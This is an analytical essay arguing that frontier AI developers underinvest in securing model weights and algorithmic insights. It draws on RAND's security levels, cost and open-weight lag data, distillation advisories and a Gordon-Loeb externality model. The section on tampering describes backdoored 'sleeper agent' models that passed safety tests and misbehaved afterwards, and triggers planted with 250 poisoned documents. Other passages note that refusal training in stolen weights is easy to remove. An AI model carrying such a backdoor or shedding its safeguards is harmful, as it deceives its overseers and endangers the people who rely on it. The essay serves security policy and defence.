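# Why AI developers underinvest in securing their models, and the case for government intervention

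## What is being protected, and what counts as underinvestment

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build a single one. The finished model is a large computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some researchers hold that developers guard their models too lightly, even though the cost of building them would seem to be reason enough to protect them. Some of these researchers conclude that governments should step in.

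Underinvestment is usually defined in economic terms. A company protects its property up to the point where more protection would cost it more than it saves. This calculation leaves out losses to people with no stake in the company, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model. The company can therefore spend enough to protect its own interests but too little to protect other people. Whether AI developers are in this position is an empirical question that depends on what a thief gains, what protection costs and who bears the losses when it fails.

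### Weights and insights

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts the text well. RAND, an American research organisation, studied only the weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they combine everything costly that goes into a model: computing power, data and improved methods. Anyone who wanted to reproduce the weights without stealing them would need all three.

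A thief needs much less. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only two more things to run the model: computing power and the architecture, which is the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word) for the models of that time. The architecture is a far smaller secret than the weights, more people in the company have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

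A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, because the same numbers, run in the same way, give the same model. For a criminal, a copy is better than access bought from the developer, who runs the model on its own servers and can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone with a copy avoids these controls and can also train the model further so that it refuses fewer harmful requests. The developer cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, so theft is not a concern for these open-weight models.

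Algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes models better or cheaper to build, are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives as one example reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A rival who had stolen this method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. A stolen weight file gives the thief a working model immediately, but only that one model, which will become outdated. A thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use an insight would gain little from it directly, but could sell it to someone who has them.

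Insights are harder to guard than model weights. They sit in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it extremely difficult, perhaps infeasible, to isolate them completely. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and hardly anyone in the company needs to read them in full, so the developer can keep them in a few places and monitor what leaves. Security rules are therefore easier to apply to weights, whose location an inspector can check, than to what engineers remember.

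### What a frontier model costs

Published figures for the cost of training differ widely, mostly because they count different things. RAND cited reports of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts later estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. By July 2026 the most expensive training run on record had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. These estimates cover hardware and energy for the run, are substantially uncertain, and exist for only some models.

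Before the final run, a developer also pays for smaller experiments, synthetic training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of this went to the final runs of models it released. They found that final runs made up 23 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The cost of the final run therefore understates the cost of developing a given set of weights, perhaps by a factor of four to ten, although the other spending also serves later models.

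Total computing bills are even larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Much of this money pays for serving customers rather than training models, but the totals show roughly how large the budgets are from which any security spending has to come.

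None of these figures measures what a developer would lose in a theft, which begins to explain the puzzle. Unlike a burgled jeweller, a developer whose weights are stolen still has the model, still sells access to it and may not even know about the theft. Its loss is whatever business the thief's use of the copy takes away, which could be worth more than the cost of training or almost nothing.

### Five grades of attacker, five levels of security

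How much protection a model needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorted attackers into five grades by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined a security level for each grade, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to stop an attacker of that grade. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies to draw up the levels. The last column of the table below gives one of the many measures RAND introduces at each level.

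| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of one operation | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources but real access | Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
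| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine work | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most | A thousand specialists, years, up to $1 billion | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

A developer at SL4 has also taken all the measures in SL1 to SL3. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a capable state will know of unreported flaws in common software. The size of the weights helps the defender. In the example at SL4, if the hardware limits transfers out to one megabyte per second, a thief needs over eleven days to remove a single terabyte, and the theft may be detected in that time.

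Some cautions apply to the scale. A budget of $10 million understates a state's capabilities, because the state has already paid for tools and staff it can reuse. The steps between levels are also uneven. SL2 leaves out disloyal employees, although RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Finally, strong security in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A developer may encrypt everything and train its staff, and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine.

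The higher levels of the scale are less certain. The specialists largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one, and it expected that developers would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

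SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of good ordinary practice. From SL3 upwards, besides costing money, the measures begin to hinder the work, because they restrict who can access the model, with what tools and from where. Some of RAND's specialists wanted the number of people with access to the weights cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut neither necessary nor feasible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same disagreement over insights. Neither side denied that strong security was needed or that it was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost.

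How much security a developer ought to have is an economic question. RAND says explicitly that its security levels do not by themselves determine the answer.

### When spending is too low

The private loss from a breach is the harm that the breached company bears itself, such as lost sales or the cost of repairs. The external loss is the harm to anyone else. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm that a decision causes to people who had no say in it. The social loss is the sum of the private and external losses.

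An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a developer faces a 3 percent risk each year that someone will steal its weights, and could lower that risk to 2 percent by spending $20 million a year. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the measure saves it an average of $10 million a year, so declining is in its own interest. But if the theft would also cost other people $4 billion, the measure saves everyone together an average of $50 million a year, two and a half times its price, and society would be better off if the developer bought it.

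The right level of security spending therefore differs for the company and for society. For the company, it is the level beyond which another dollar of security reduces its expected private loss by less than a dollar. For society, the same test applies to the expected social loss. Both levels depend on how fast spending lowers the chance of a breach. Underinvestment means spending less than society's level, or more exactly, less than the amount that would minimise the expected social loss plus the cost of security. That cost includes slower research and later products, and the public bears some of it. Economists call it a market failure when companies and their customers, each following their own interest, leave society worse off than it could be. Underinvestment caused by an externality is a standard example.

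RAND makes much the same distinction in different terms. It observes that developers have always had a commercial reason to secure their models, and that the possible danger to national security adds a second reason, the interest of the wider public. RAND considers it reasonable to let each organisation set its own security goals when it is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but sees a problem when a lapse has consequences for society.

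Some risk remains even at the level of security that is best for society. Suppose that the developer in the example could spend another $100 million a year to cut the risk from 2 percent to 1. This would again save $50 million on average, only half the cost, so even a government that counted every victim's loss in full should leave the money unspent. A 2 percent risk is then the best available, and over a few decades such a developer would more likely than not suffer a theft despite spending the right amount on security.

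A breach therefore does not prove underinvestment. Attackers have got into American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Nor does the absence of known breaches prove that a developer has invested enough. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by the best-equipped states. Showing underinvestment requires comparing what a developer spends with what further spending would achieve, which is much harder than counting incidents.

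A developer may also spend too little because it misjudges the danger it faces. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know about certain tools that states use, or thought they were impossible. Better information would correct this mistake, because the company would then spend more in its own interest. With an externality, even a perfectly informed company would still ignore other people's losses when deciding how much to spend. The case for compelling developers, rather than advising them, therefore rests mainly on the externality.

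### The argument for intervention

The argument concerns sabotage as well as theft. Sabotage here means secretly changing a model or the systems that train it. RAND's security levels do not measure protection against sabotage, although many defences against theft would also help against it.

1. *Theft or sabotage of a frontier model would do great harm to outsiders.* There is some reason to think so. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons. A thief could run a stolen model without those safeguards. But outsiders can also gain when a capability spreads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it a highly contested question whether the spread of broad improvements in AI harms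 society on balance.

2. *The developer does not bear that harm, through the market or the law.* If customers would desert a careless developer, or courts would make it pay its victims in full, the external loss would come home to the company and its own interest would be guide enough.

3. *More security would be worth its cost.* A large external loss is not sufficient for this. If the likeliest thief is a state that would get in regardless, the extra money buys little, and the specialists who doubt that anything can stop such a state have in effect denied this premise for SL5.

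4. *Government can bring spending closer to the right level at acceptable cost.* A rule can miss in either direction. RAND warns that a loose framework may leave those who follow it insecure, and that a rigid one may draw a company's attention away from its actual weaknesses and towards a list of requirements. Someone who accepts the first three premises may still reject this one, and would then have to regard underinvestment as a real fault that government is in no position to mend.

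## Who bears the losses when a model is stolen

The first two premises depend on how the loss from a theft is split between the developer and everyone else, and that split depends on who the thief is. A rival company that sells the stolen model takes the developer's customers. A hostile state that uses it in secret may do great harm to other people without causing the developer any loss.

### What the developer loses

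A developer whose model is stolen keeps its own copy but is no longer the only one that has it. Before the theft, anyone who wanted the model had to buy access from the developer, so the developer could charge more than if it had an equally good competitor. This extra profit would have ended anyway once competitors caught up lawfully. The sales lost to theft are therefore worth at most the extra profit the developer would have earned until then, regardless of how much it spent on training.

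Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model earns its developer $300 million a month more than it would if a competitor had an equal model, and that competitors need five months to build one. If a thief starts selling a perfect copy on release day, the developer loses up to $1.5 billion. If the thief starts four months later, the developer loses at most $300 million, and if the thief never sells the copy, the developer loses no sales.

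Competitors catch up within months. The closest competitors are often open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines. For each major open-weight release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) had first reached the same score on a common index. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

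Other methods give longer lags. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, so the lag on secret questions may be the better guide to ordinary work.

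Prices come under pressure just as quickly. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text answers and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60 percent of the price. Many customers stay with the leader anyway. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, attributes this to the best closed models "unlocking even more valuable tasks" while open ones catch up on the old tasks. A developer in this position depends on its newest model for revenue. Losing that model's weights hurts the developer for a few months, and losing the methods for building the successor could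 hurt it for longer.

A breach also costs money to investigate and repair, and it may damage the company's reputation. But its reputation suffers only if customers find out about the theft and care about it. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought that most attacks by the best-equipped states never become public. Customers whose own data is safe may also have little reason to care, since they lose nothing directly when someone copies the weights and might even benefit if a cheaper copy came on the market.

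### How the split depends on the thief

A stolen model that stays inside China displaces few American sales. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to an American congressional commission, notes that American AI companies do not offer their services in China and that China's internet filter also blocks them. Outside China, Lohn says, cheap Chinese models already undercut American services. Even large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers and keep sensitive data there.

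A stolen model could end up in products of this kind without anyone recognising it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes how this could happen through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The thief would use it to transfer the stolen model's abilities to a smaller and cheaper model, and Chinese companies could then offer similar abilities at much lower prices.

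Criminals have fewer opportunities to sell services based on a stolen model. A gang can use the model for fraud or extortion, but banks and hospitals will not buy AI services from a gang. Its most likely customers are other criminals, whom the developer would have turned away. The table shows how losses are usually divided for different types of attacker, excluding any damages a court might award.

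| Attacker | What the developer loses | What other people lose |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company that sells the model, or one trained on it | Customers and profit, up to the remaining value of exclusivity | Little at first, since customers pay less; more if the rival drops the safeguards |
| A criminal group | Repair costs and hardly any sales | Money and data taken from the victims of its attacks |
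| A state that keeps the copy for its spies and armed forces | Almost nothing if the theft stays secret | Security against espionage, sabotage and attack |
| A state that passes the copy to its own industry | Sales outside that state's home market | The same, plus some of the national lead |
| Someone who publishes the weights | Much of its exclusivity | Protection from anyone who misuses the model |
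| A saboteur who alters the model | Nothing until discovery, then possibly a great deal | Whatever damage the altered model does |

The developer loses most in the first row, where outsiders lose least. The reverse is true in the rows on secret state use and sabotage. So even a company that estimated its own losses perfectly would rank its attackers in a different order than the public would.

### Misuse of a stolen model

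Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, suggests how much the public can benefit when a developer controls who has access to a model. The company described it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use flaws in other software to break into it) entirely on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that the company first gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. A thief who had taken the weights in April could have hunted for the same flaws before they were fixed. Most of the resulting losses would have fallen on the users of that software, few of whom had any dealings with Anthropic.

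Lohn adds two reasons why such a company attracts spies. Because Mythos was not on sale, China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. The company also held a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws, which an intruder could have used without running the model.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows that GLM-5.3, a free, open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could cheaply attack users of the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes had not yet reached them. The losses from such an attack would fall on Firefox's roughly 200 million users and on Mozilla, which makes the browser. Z.ai would lose nothing unless someone held it responsible. GLM-5.3 was not stolen, but an attack would have had the same victims if it had been.

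Whoever steals a model also escapes the developer's controls on its use. Even the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

The evidence on weapons is weaker than the evidence on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues describe companies that could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, which does not show that the models would do so. But the possible loss is so large that even a small probability of it could outweigh everything the developer has at stake, and nearly all of that loss would fall on outsiders.

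Even for cyberattacks, the size of the public loss is uncertain. In April 2026 Lohn judged the danger that AI would greatly increase China's ability to carry out intrusions "more hypothetical than realized", and thought it unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. A state with good models and skilled hackers of its own also gains less from a stolen model than a criminal group does. These are reasons to lower estimates of the public loss, but not to think the developer would bear more of it.

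### The loss of a national lead

American writers on security often treat the theft of a model as the loss of the country's lead over China. According to The Cipher Brief, stolen unreleased models could strengthen China's armed forces and cyber operations and help its researchers build the next generation of models. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that the government should act on distillation because it has its own interest, separate from the companies' commercial interest, in keeping advanced abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

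The American government has already acted on this interest at a developer's expense. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers and restored them on July 1. The directive concerned access rather than theft, but it shows that the government and the company put very different values on keeping a model out of foreign hands.

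The size of the social loss from a lost lead depends on whose losses one counts. If China gains an industrial advantage that the United States loses, the American government would count a loss, while someone who gives equal weight to people everywhere would see mainly a transfer from one country to another. That person would still count a higher risk of war or more effective surveillance of dissidents as losses. People arguing for American regulation can reasonably start from American losses, but they should state that they are doing so.

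The importance of the lead itself is also debatable. Lohn argues that American companies want the most capable model at almost any cost, while China wants its models used as widely as possible, which requires only that they be good enough and cheap. On this view, a stolen frontier model would help China's armed forces and spies more than its exports.

### Tampering that costs nothing in peacetime

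The clearest case of an external loss is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until an attacker gives a signal. Planting one doesn't involve copying the model. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, proposes a national programme to protect AI systems against states. In the essay, Nevo imagines a foreign adversary planting a backdoor in an American model for use in a war. Until the adversary gives the signal, the model works normally, customers renew their contracts and, as Nevo points out, the company's profits are unaffected.

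The losses would come later and fall on others. If an army used the model to plan its supplies, or a power company used it to write control software, the adversary could make the model fail when that would do the most harm. Researchers have shown that parts of this are possible. The Cipher Brief describes experimental "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests and misbehaved afterwards, and Lohn mentions American studies in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger. These experiments do not show that a state has put a backdoor into a commercial model, or that it could control one reliably for years.

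The company would also have something to lose. If someone discovered the backdoor, its government customers would probably leave, and a war that disabled its other customers would hurt its business too. But a company setting this year's budget has to weigh a definite expense against a loss that may never come. The most it can lose is the whole value of the business, which is far less than a country could lose in a war.

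The company also has an incentive not to look hard for tampering. Searching for backdoors costs money, and the most useful result, finding one, would be bad news for the company. A company that searches less saves money and avoids the bad news, while the people who rely on the model continue to bear the risk. By contrast, a company wants to prevent ordinary theft to keep its product from rivals. No rival gains from a dormant backdoor, so the company has a much weaker commercial motive to guard against one.

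### Losses that are someone else's gain

A company's loss can also overstate the loss to society, because some of what the company loses may go to someone else. Economists call this a transfer, and it leaves society's total unchanged because one person gains exactly what another loses.

Suppose ten million customers each pay a developer $30 a year for a model that costs $10 per customer to run. The developer makes a profit of $200 million a year. A rival then steals the weights and sells the same service, and competition pushes the price down to $15. If each company ends up with half the customers, each makes $25 million a year. The developer has lost $175 million a year, while the rival has gained $25 million and the customers together save $150 million, so the gains equal the loss. If the lower price also attracts people who would not have paid $30, the combined gains exceed the developer's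 loss.

The developer in this example would pay up to $175 million a year to prevent a theft that costs society nothing in the short run, so its incentive to protect the model is too strong. If the rival is foreign and the government counts only its own citizens, who include the developer and all the customers, the national loss is $25 million, a seventh of the developer's loss. The Cipher Brief cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. Even if that estimate is accurate, it leaves out what the companies' customers gained from cheaper products.

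The example leaves out theft's effect on future models. A developer that expects thieves to take its profits has less reason to spend money on research, so customers may wait longer for better models. That would be a loss to society, and preventing such losses is the usual reason for protecting trade secrets by law. Writers on AI disagree about the size of this loss, mostly when discussing lawful competition. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) reports a claim by Dean Ball of OpenAI that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models. Stout replies that this is ordinary competition, because customers who switch have decided that the frontier model is not worth its price.

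Stout also points to Linux, a free operating system that copied many functions of Windows and became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Unlike the programmers of Linux, a thief takes work that someone else paid for. Still, developers have kept raising their budgets while open-weight models trailed their own models by months, so a short period of exclusivity has evidently been enough to attract investment so far.

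The effort spent on theft and defence is also a social cost. If a rival spends $10 million trying to break in and the developer spends $10 million trying to keep it out, $20 million of skilled work goes into determining who receives a profit.

A developer can spend too much on security against some thieves and too little against others. Suppose that theft by a rival would cost the developer $1 billion and society $200 million, while theft by a foreign intelligence service would cost the developer $100 million and society $5 billion. Two security measures each cost $10 million a year. One lowers the yearly risk of theft by rivals by two percentage points, and the other lowers the risk from the intelligence service by the same amount. On average, the measure against rivals saves the developer $20 million a year and society $4 million, while the measure against the intelligence service saves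 the developer $2 million and society $100 million. A developer that follows its own interest buys only the measure against rivals, even though only the other measure saves society more than it costs.

### How far self-interest goes

Many security measures stop both rivals and spies, which is the best reason to think that developers' self-interest is enough. The public can benefit from protection that a company bought to keep out competitors, and if the company fears them enough, it may buy all the protection the public needs.

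Developers earn much of their income from their newest model, so they have reason to protect it. Nevo, who argues for government action, accepts that they have "strong incentives to protect their intellectual property". Even espionage can reduce their sales, because a state that steals a model may pass it to its own companies. Some customers also demand security. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, predicts that governments and businesses will be more cautious buyers than consumers. A developer that wants defence contracts has good reason to avoid a public scandal over stolen weights.

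The commercial case for security is strong when the threat is ordinary thieves. Protection against opportunists, criminals and disloyal employees, roughly RAND's SL1 to SL3, also protects the developer's product against competitors. The case is weakest at SL4 and SL5, which cost the most and slow research the most, because their additional measures mainly stop capable states. Some of those states would share a stolen model with their industry, but others would keep it secret, and the developer would then lose hardly any sales.

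Government contracts fill only part of this gap. A defence ministry can insist on strong protection for the systems it buys, but the developer may keep other copies of the same weights for its ordinary customers and researchers. The contract also has to be worth more than the required security costs. Consumers have less influence because, as CNAS notes, they may know too little about the risks, some of which fall on other people. A model used only inside the company has no outside customers to demand security, and CNAS thinks the resulting dangers are difficult for governments to manage. Such a model may be very valuable, which gives the company good reason to keep it from rivals but less reason to consider what a hostile state could do with it.

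The developer's and the public's interests in securing a model diverge further over time. A developer cares less about guarding a model once competitors have matched it. The public's interest in preventing copying also declines, since a thief gains little from a model with free equivalents. But the public's interest in preventing tampering may grow, because an old model can remain in use in hospitals, banks or weapons systems long after it has stopped earning its developer much money.

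### Open-weight models and distillation

How quickly open-weight models catch up also supports an objection to the first premise. If anyone can download a comparable model a few months later, a theft does little lasting harm. And if competitors can copy a model's abilities by distillation, even strong protection for the weights blocks only one way of obtaining those abilities.

American agencies take the second part of the objection seriously but draw a different conclusion from it. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The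 agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that it makes training a frontier model cheaper and considerably faster.

According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They sent requests through intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hid their origin, and spread the requests over several providers so that no single provider saw the whole campaign. They also collected the models' written-out reasoning, which is more useful for training than bare answers. The agencies say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

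The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. These measures all concern the service that the developer sells. Paying customers could copy a model's abilities through that service even if the developer stored the weights on a completely isolated network.

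Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after the first versions of V3 and R1 had appeared. The general accusation is better supported. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lohn notes that OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have made similar accusations. All three companies compete with the firms they accuse, but they are also the ones with access to the account data.

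Distillation copies a model imperfectly. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said the copies lacked the full abilities of the originals and sold for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Tests of Kimi K3 fit this description. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

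The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents these results as support for the accusation that Moonshot distilled an American model. They are weak evidence, since a developer that had copied nothing could also lag in one field. But distillation could plausibly leave such a gap, because a distiller learns from the answers a model gives, and the public versions of the leading models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. A thief with the weights can remove those safeguards and obtain the capabilities they block.

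The gap between open-weight and closed models does not last long. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could build exploits from start to finish, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They also found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but AISI has since found that open-weight models are catching up at the same speed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in December 2026, reported that Moonshot's newer model, whose weights became public in November, matched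 a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

Even a lag of a few months can matter a great deal. AISI values it because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. A theft takes away some of that time, and an earlier theft takes away more. Let *d* be the number of months between finishing a model and releasing it, *L* the number of months from release until an open-weight model equals it, and *t* the number of months from finishing the model to the theft. The thief then has the model *d* + *L* − *t* months before an open-weight equivalent is available. If the developer tests a model for two months before release and the lag is five months, a theft on the day the model is finished gives the thief a lead of seven months. A theft six months later gives a lead of one month, and a theft after seven months gives none, because an equivalent model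 is already free to download.

By Raschka's measure, a thief in early December 2026 would have gained little general ability from any model released before September. The longest estimates of the lag move that cutoff back to about February, and AISI's results put it at around June for cyberattacks. The objection therefore applies to older public models, where it is largely right because spending heavily to keep their weights secret would prevent little misuse.

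The argument that competitors would soon catch up without theft fails for the newest models in their first months, and most clearly for unreleased ones. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, and developers' private models may be well ahead of the public ones researchers use to measure how far open-weight developers lag. That lag also depends partly on security. Open-weight developers trail by months when they mostly cannot get the leaders' weights. If theft became routine, they could start from a stolen copy and catch up sooner.

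Freely available models of similar ability also do not protect against tampering. An adversary that wants to disable the model inside a particular power grid has to alter that model, and having a similar one available online does not protect the people who depend on the grid.

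## How large the shortfall could be: a worked model

A developer that ignores other people's losses will tend to spend too little on security, but the size of the shortfall depends on how much protection extra spending buys. If a modest sum makes a model very hard to steal, the developer will spend it to protect itself, and the public will be fairly safe too. If every reduction in risk is expensive, the developer may stop early or spend nothing. Economists have a standard model of how much a company will spend on security, and a small change to it accounts for outsiders' losses.

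### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a given set of information. They had in mind such things as customer lists and strategic plans, but the set could equally be the weights of an AI model. They describe the problem with four quantities:

- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds nothing to the security it already has.
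- *L*, the loss, is what a breach would cost, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all.
- *z* is the additional amount the company spends on security.
- *S*(*z*, *v*), the breach function, is the probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent *z*.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money can bring the probability as close to zero as the company likes, but never to zero.

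If the company spends nothing more, its expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z*, its expected loss falls to *S*(*z*, *v*) × *L*. The net benefit of the spending is therefore

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The company does best by spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar.

To get a figure out of this rule, one needs a particular breach function. The simplest that Gordon and Loeb use is

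*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)

Here *α* measures how much protection a dollar buys. Its inverse, 1/*α*, is easier to interpret, because it is the amount of money that halves the probability of a breach. The next halving costs twice as much, and the one after that twice as much again. With this function, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar when *αvL* / (*αz* + 1)² = 1, and solving for *z* gives the best amount to spend:

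*z*\* = (√(*αvL*) − 1) / *α*

When *αvL* is 1 or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the company should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar. This happens whenever halving the risk would cost at least as much as the company's whole expected loss.

### Adding other people's losses

Gordon and Loeb left externalities out of their first model and named them as a subject for later work. In 2015 they added them, working with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou. The company still chooses its spending based on its private loss, while the best amount for society comes from the same formula with the social loss in place of *L*.

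Their numerical example concerns a small company. An attack has a 64 percent chance of success, and spending $100,000 on security would halve that chance. A breach would cost the company $400,000, so *αvL* is 2.56, its square root is 1.6, and the company spends $60,000. If a breach would also cost outsiders $400,000, the best amount for society is $126,274. The company falls short of that by $66,274, or 52.48 percent.

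At the level of spending the company chooses, the last dollar saves the company exactly one dollar and saves society as a whole two, because the social loss is twice the private loss. This holds for any smooth breach function, as long as the company spends something. How much more spending is worthwhile depends on the function, because the benefit of each additional dollar may fall quickly or slowly.

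### A frontier developer

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone is certain to attack a frontier developer and has a 50 percent chance of stealing its weights. A theft would cost the developer $4 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $100 billion. That is a very large loss for one theft. By comparison, *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev et al., 2021) cites a government estimate that all malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016.

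If the attackers are criminals or industrial spies, $100 million might be enough to halve the risk, which makes *α* equal to 10⁻⁸ per dollar. The developer then spends about $347 million, leaving an 11 percent chance of theft. The best amount for society, including the developer, is about $2.14 billion, which would reduce the chance to 2 percent. The developer spends about a sixth of that amount, which raises society's total expected cost by about $7 billion.

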